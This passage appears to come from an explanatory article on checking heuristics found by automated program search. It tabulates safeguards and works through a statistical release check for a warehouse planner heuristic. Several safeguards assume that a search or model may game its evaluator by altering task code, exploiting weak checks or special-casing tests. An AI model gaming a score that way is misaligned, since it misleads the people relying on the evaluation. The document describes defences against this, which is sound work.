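| Safeguard | Error it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edit limits | Scoring error from altered task code | Bad output from permitted code |
| Output contract | Scoring error from incomplete answers | Conditions nobody wrote down |
| Exact verification | Scoring error from tolerances | A score that measures the wrong thing |
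| Hidden kernel tests | Scoring error from weak output checks | Faults that those inputs do not trigger |
| Second model reading the code | Scoring error, some overfitting | Exploits it does not recognise |
| Attack and repair of the evaluator | Scoring error | Faults the attacker does not find |
| Repeated measurement | Noise | Any error that recurs in every run |
| Held-out set, used once | Overfitting | Scoring error, new kinds of instance |
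| Reusable held-out set | Overfitting, over many checks | The same, and everything once the budget is gone |
| Out-of-distribution test | Distribution shift | Changes outside the test |
| Instances that defeat the program | Overfitting, distribution shift | Changes the attacker cannot make |
| Trial in real use | All four, in combination | Rare failures, and which error caused a loss |

Scoring error should come first in practice, because a faulty evaluator also distorts every later measurement.

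### A release check for one heuristic

Suppose a warehouse uses a planner to direct its robots, and a program search has evolved a new heuristic for the planner. With the current heuristic, the planner takes 8 seconds per task on average. The warehouse wants plans sooner, but will accept the new heuristic only if it rarely does worse than the current one.

**The team freezes the program** by choosing one heuristic and making no further edits to it or the evaluator. The team runs the heuristic in a process that cannot change the timer or the tests.

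Separate code checks the search program's output by replaying every plan from the starting state and confirming that each action is allowed and all the goals are met. A single invalid plan stops the release. A second model and a person also read the program's code to look for special cases.

**A fallback limits the possible loss.** If the planner finds no plan within 5 seconds using the new heuristic, it starts again with the current one. The new heuristic therefore adds at most 5 seconds to any task.

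**Comparison on fresh tasks.** The team randomly draws 28,000 tasks, about as many as Karimi and colleagues used for each benchmark, from records made after the search. It runs the current and new heuristics on every task on the same machine, repeats timings that vary, and subtracts the current heuristic's time from the new one's. Suppose the average difference is −3 seconds.

**Allow for sampling error.** Karimi and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a random sample's distribution can differ from the true one. With 99 percent confidence, the share of tasks above any given time difference is wrong by at most

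√(ln(2/0.01) / (2 × 28,000)) ≈ 0.0097,

or about one percentage point. At worst, then, 1 percent of all tasks have the maximum loss *M*, and the worst 4 percent of the sample make up the rest of the worst 5 percent. If *W* is the average difference over that 4 percent, the true average over the worst 5 percent is at most

(*M* + 4*W*) / 5.

With *M* = 5 and *W* = −1.9, this upper limit is −0.52 seconds, so the heuristic passes. Suppose instead that 1.5 percent of the tasks reach the time limit and the other 2.5 percent in the worst group save 1 second each. *W* becomes 1.25 and the upper limit becomes 2 seconds, so the heuristic fails the check, even though its average over all tasks could still be close to −3 seconds.

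The sample has to be large. With 1,000 tasks, the possible error is 5.1 percentage points, so the entire worst 5 percent could have the maximum loss, and no result could pass. The current heuristic must also leave room for improvement. If it is already as fast as possible on 10 percent of tasks, no replacement can pass, and the team can find this out before running a search.

A search can fail to produce a passing heuristic even when it aims for one. In Karimi and colleagues' experiments, 24 of 35 searches produced a heuristic that passed, and on one of the seven benchmarks no search did. Many of their server-placement heuristics also met the time limit in training but exceeded it on new instances, so a check should cover every quantity that matters to the user, not only the one in the score.

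The guarantee covers only tasks like those in the records, so the team also tests the new heuristic on larger warehouses, more robots and unusual layouts. If it does well with up to 40 robots but badly with 60, the planner can use it for the smaller tasks and keep the current heuristic for the rest.

The planner first tries the new heuristic on 5 percent of new real tasks, chosen at random, and compares their times with those of the other tasks. A rise in the share of tasks that reach the 5-second limit is an early sign that the tasks have changed.

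If the heuristic fails and the team repairs it after studying the failures, the next check needs new tasks. If the team tests five finalists on the same tasks, the chance of wrongly passing at least one could reach 5 percent. Requiring 99.8 percent confidence for each finalist brings that maximum back to 1 percent and raises the possible error only from 0.97 to 1.11 percentage points. This works because the team chose all five before seeing any results.
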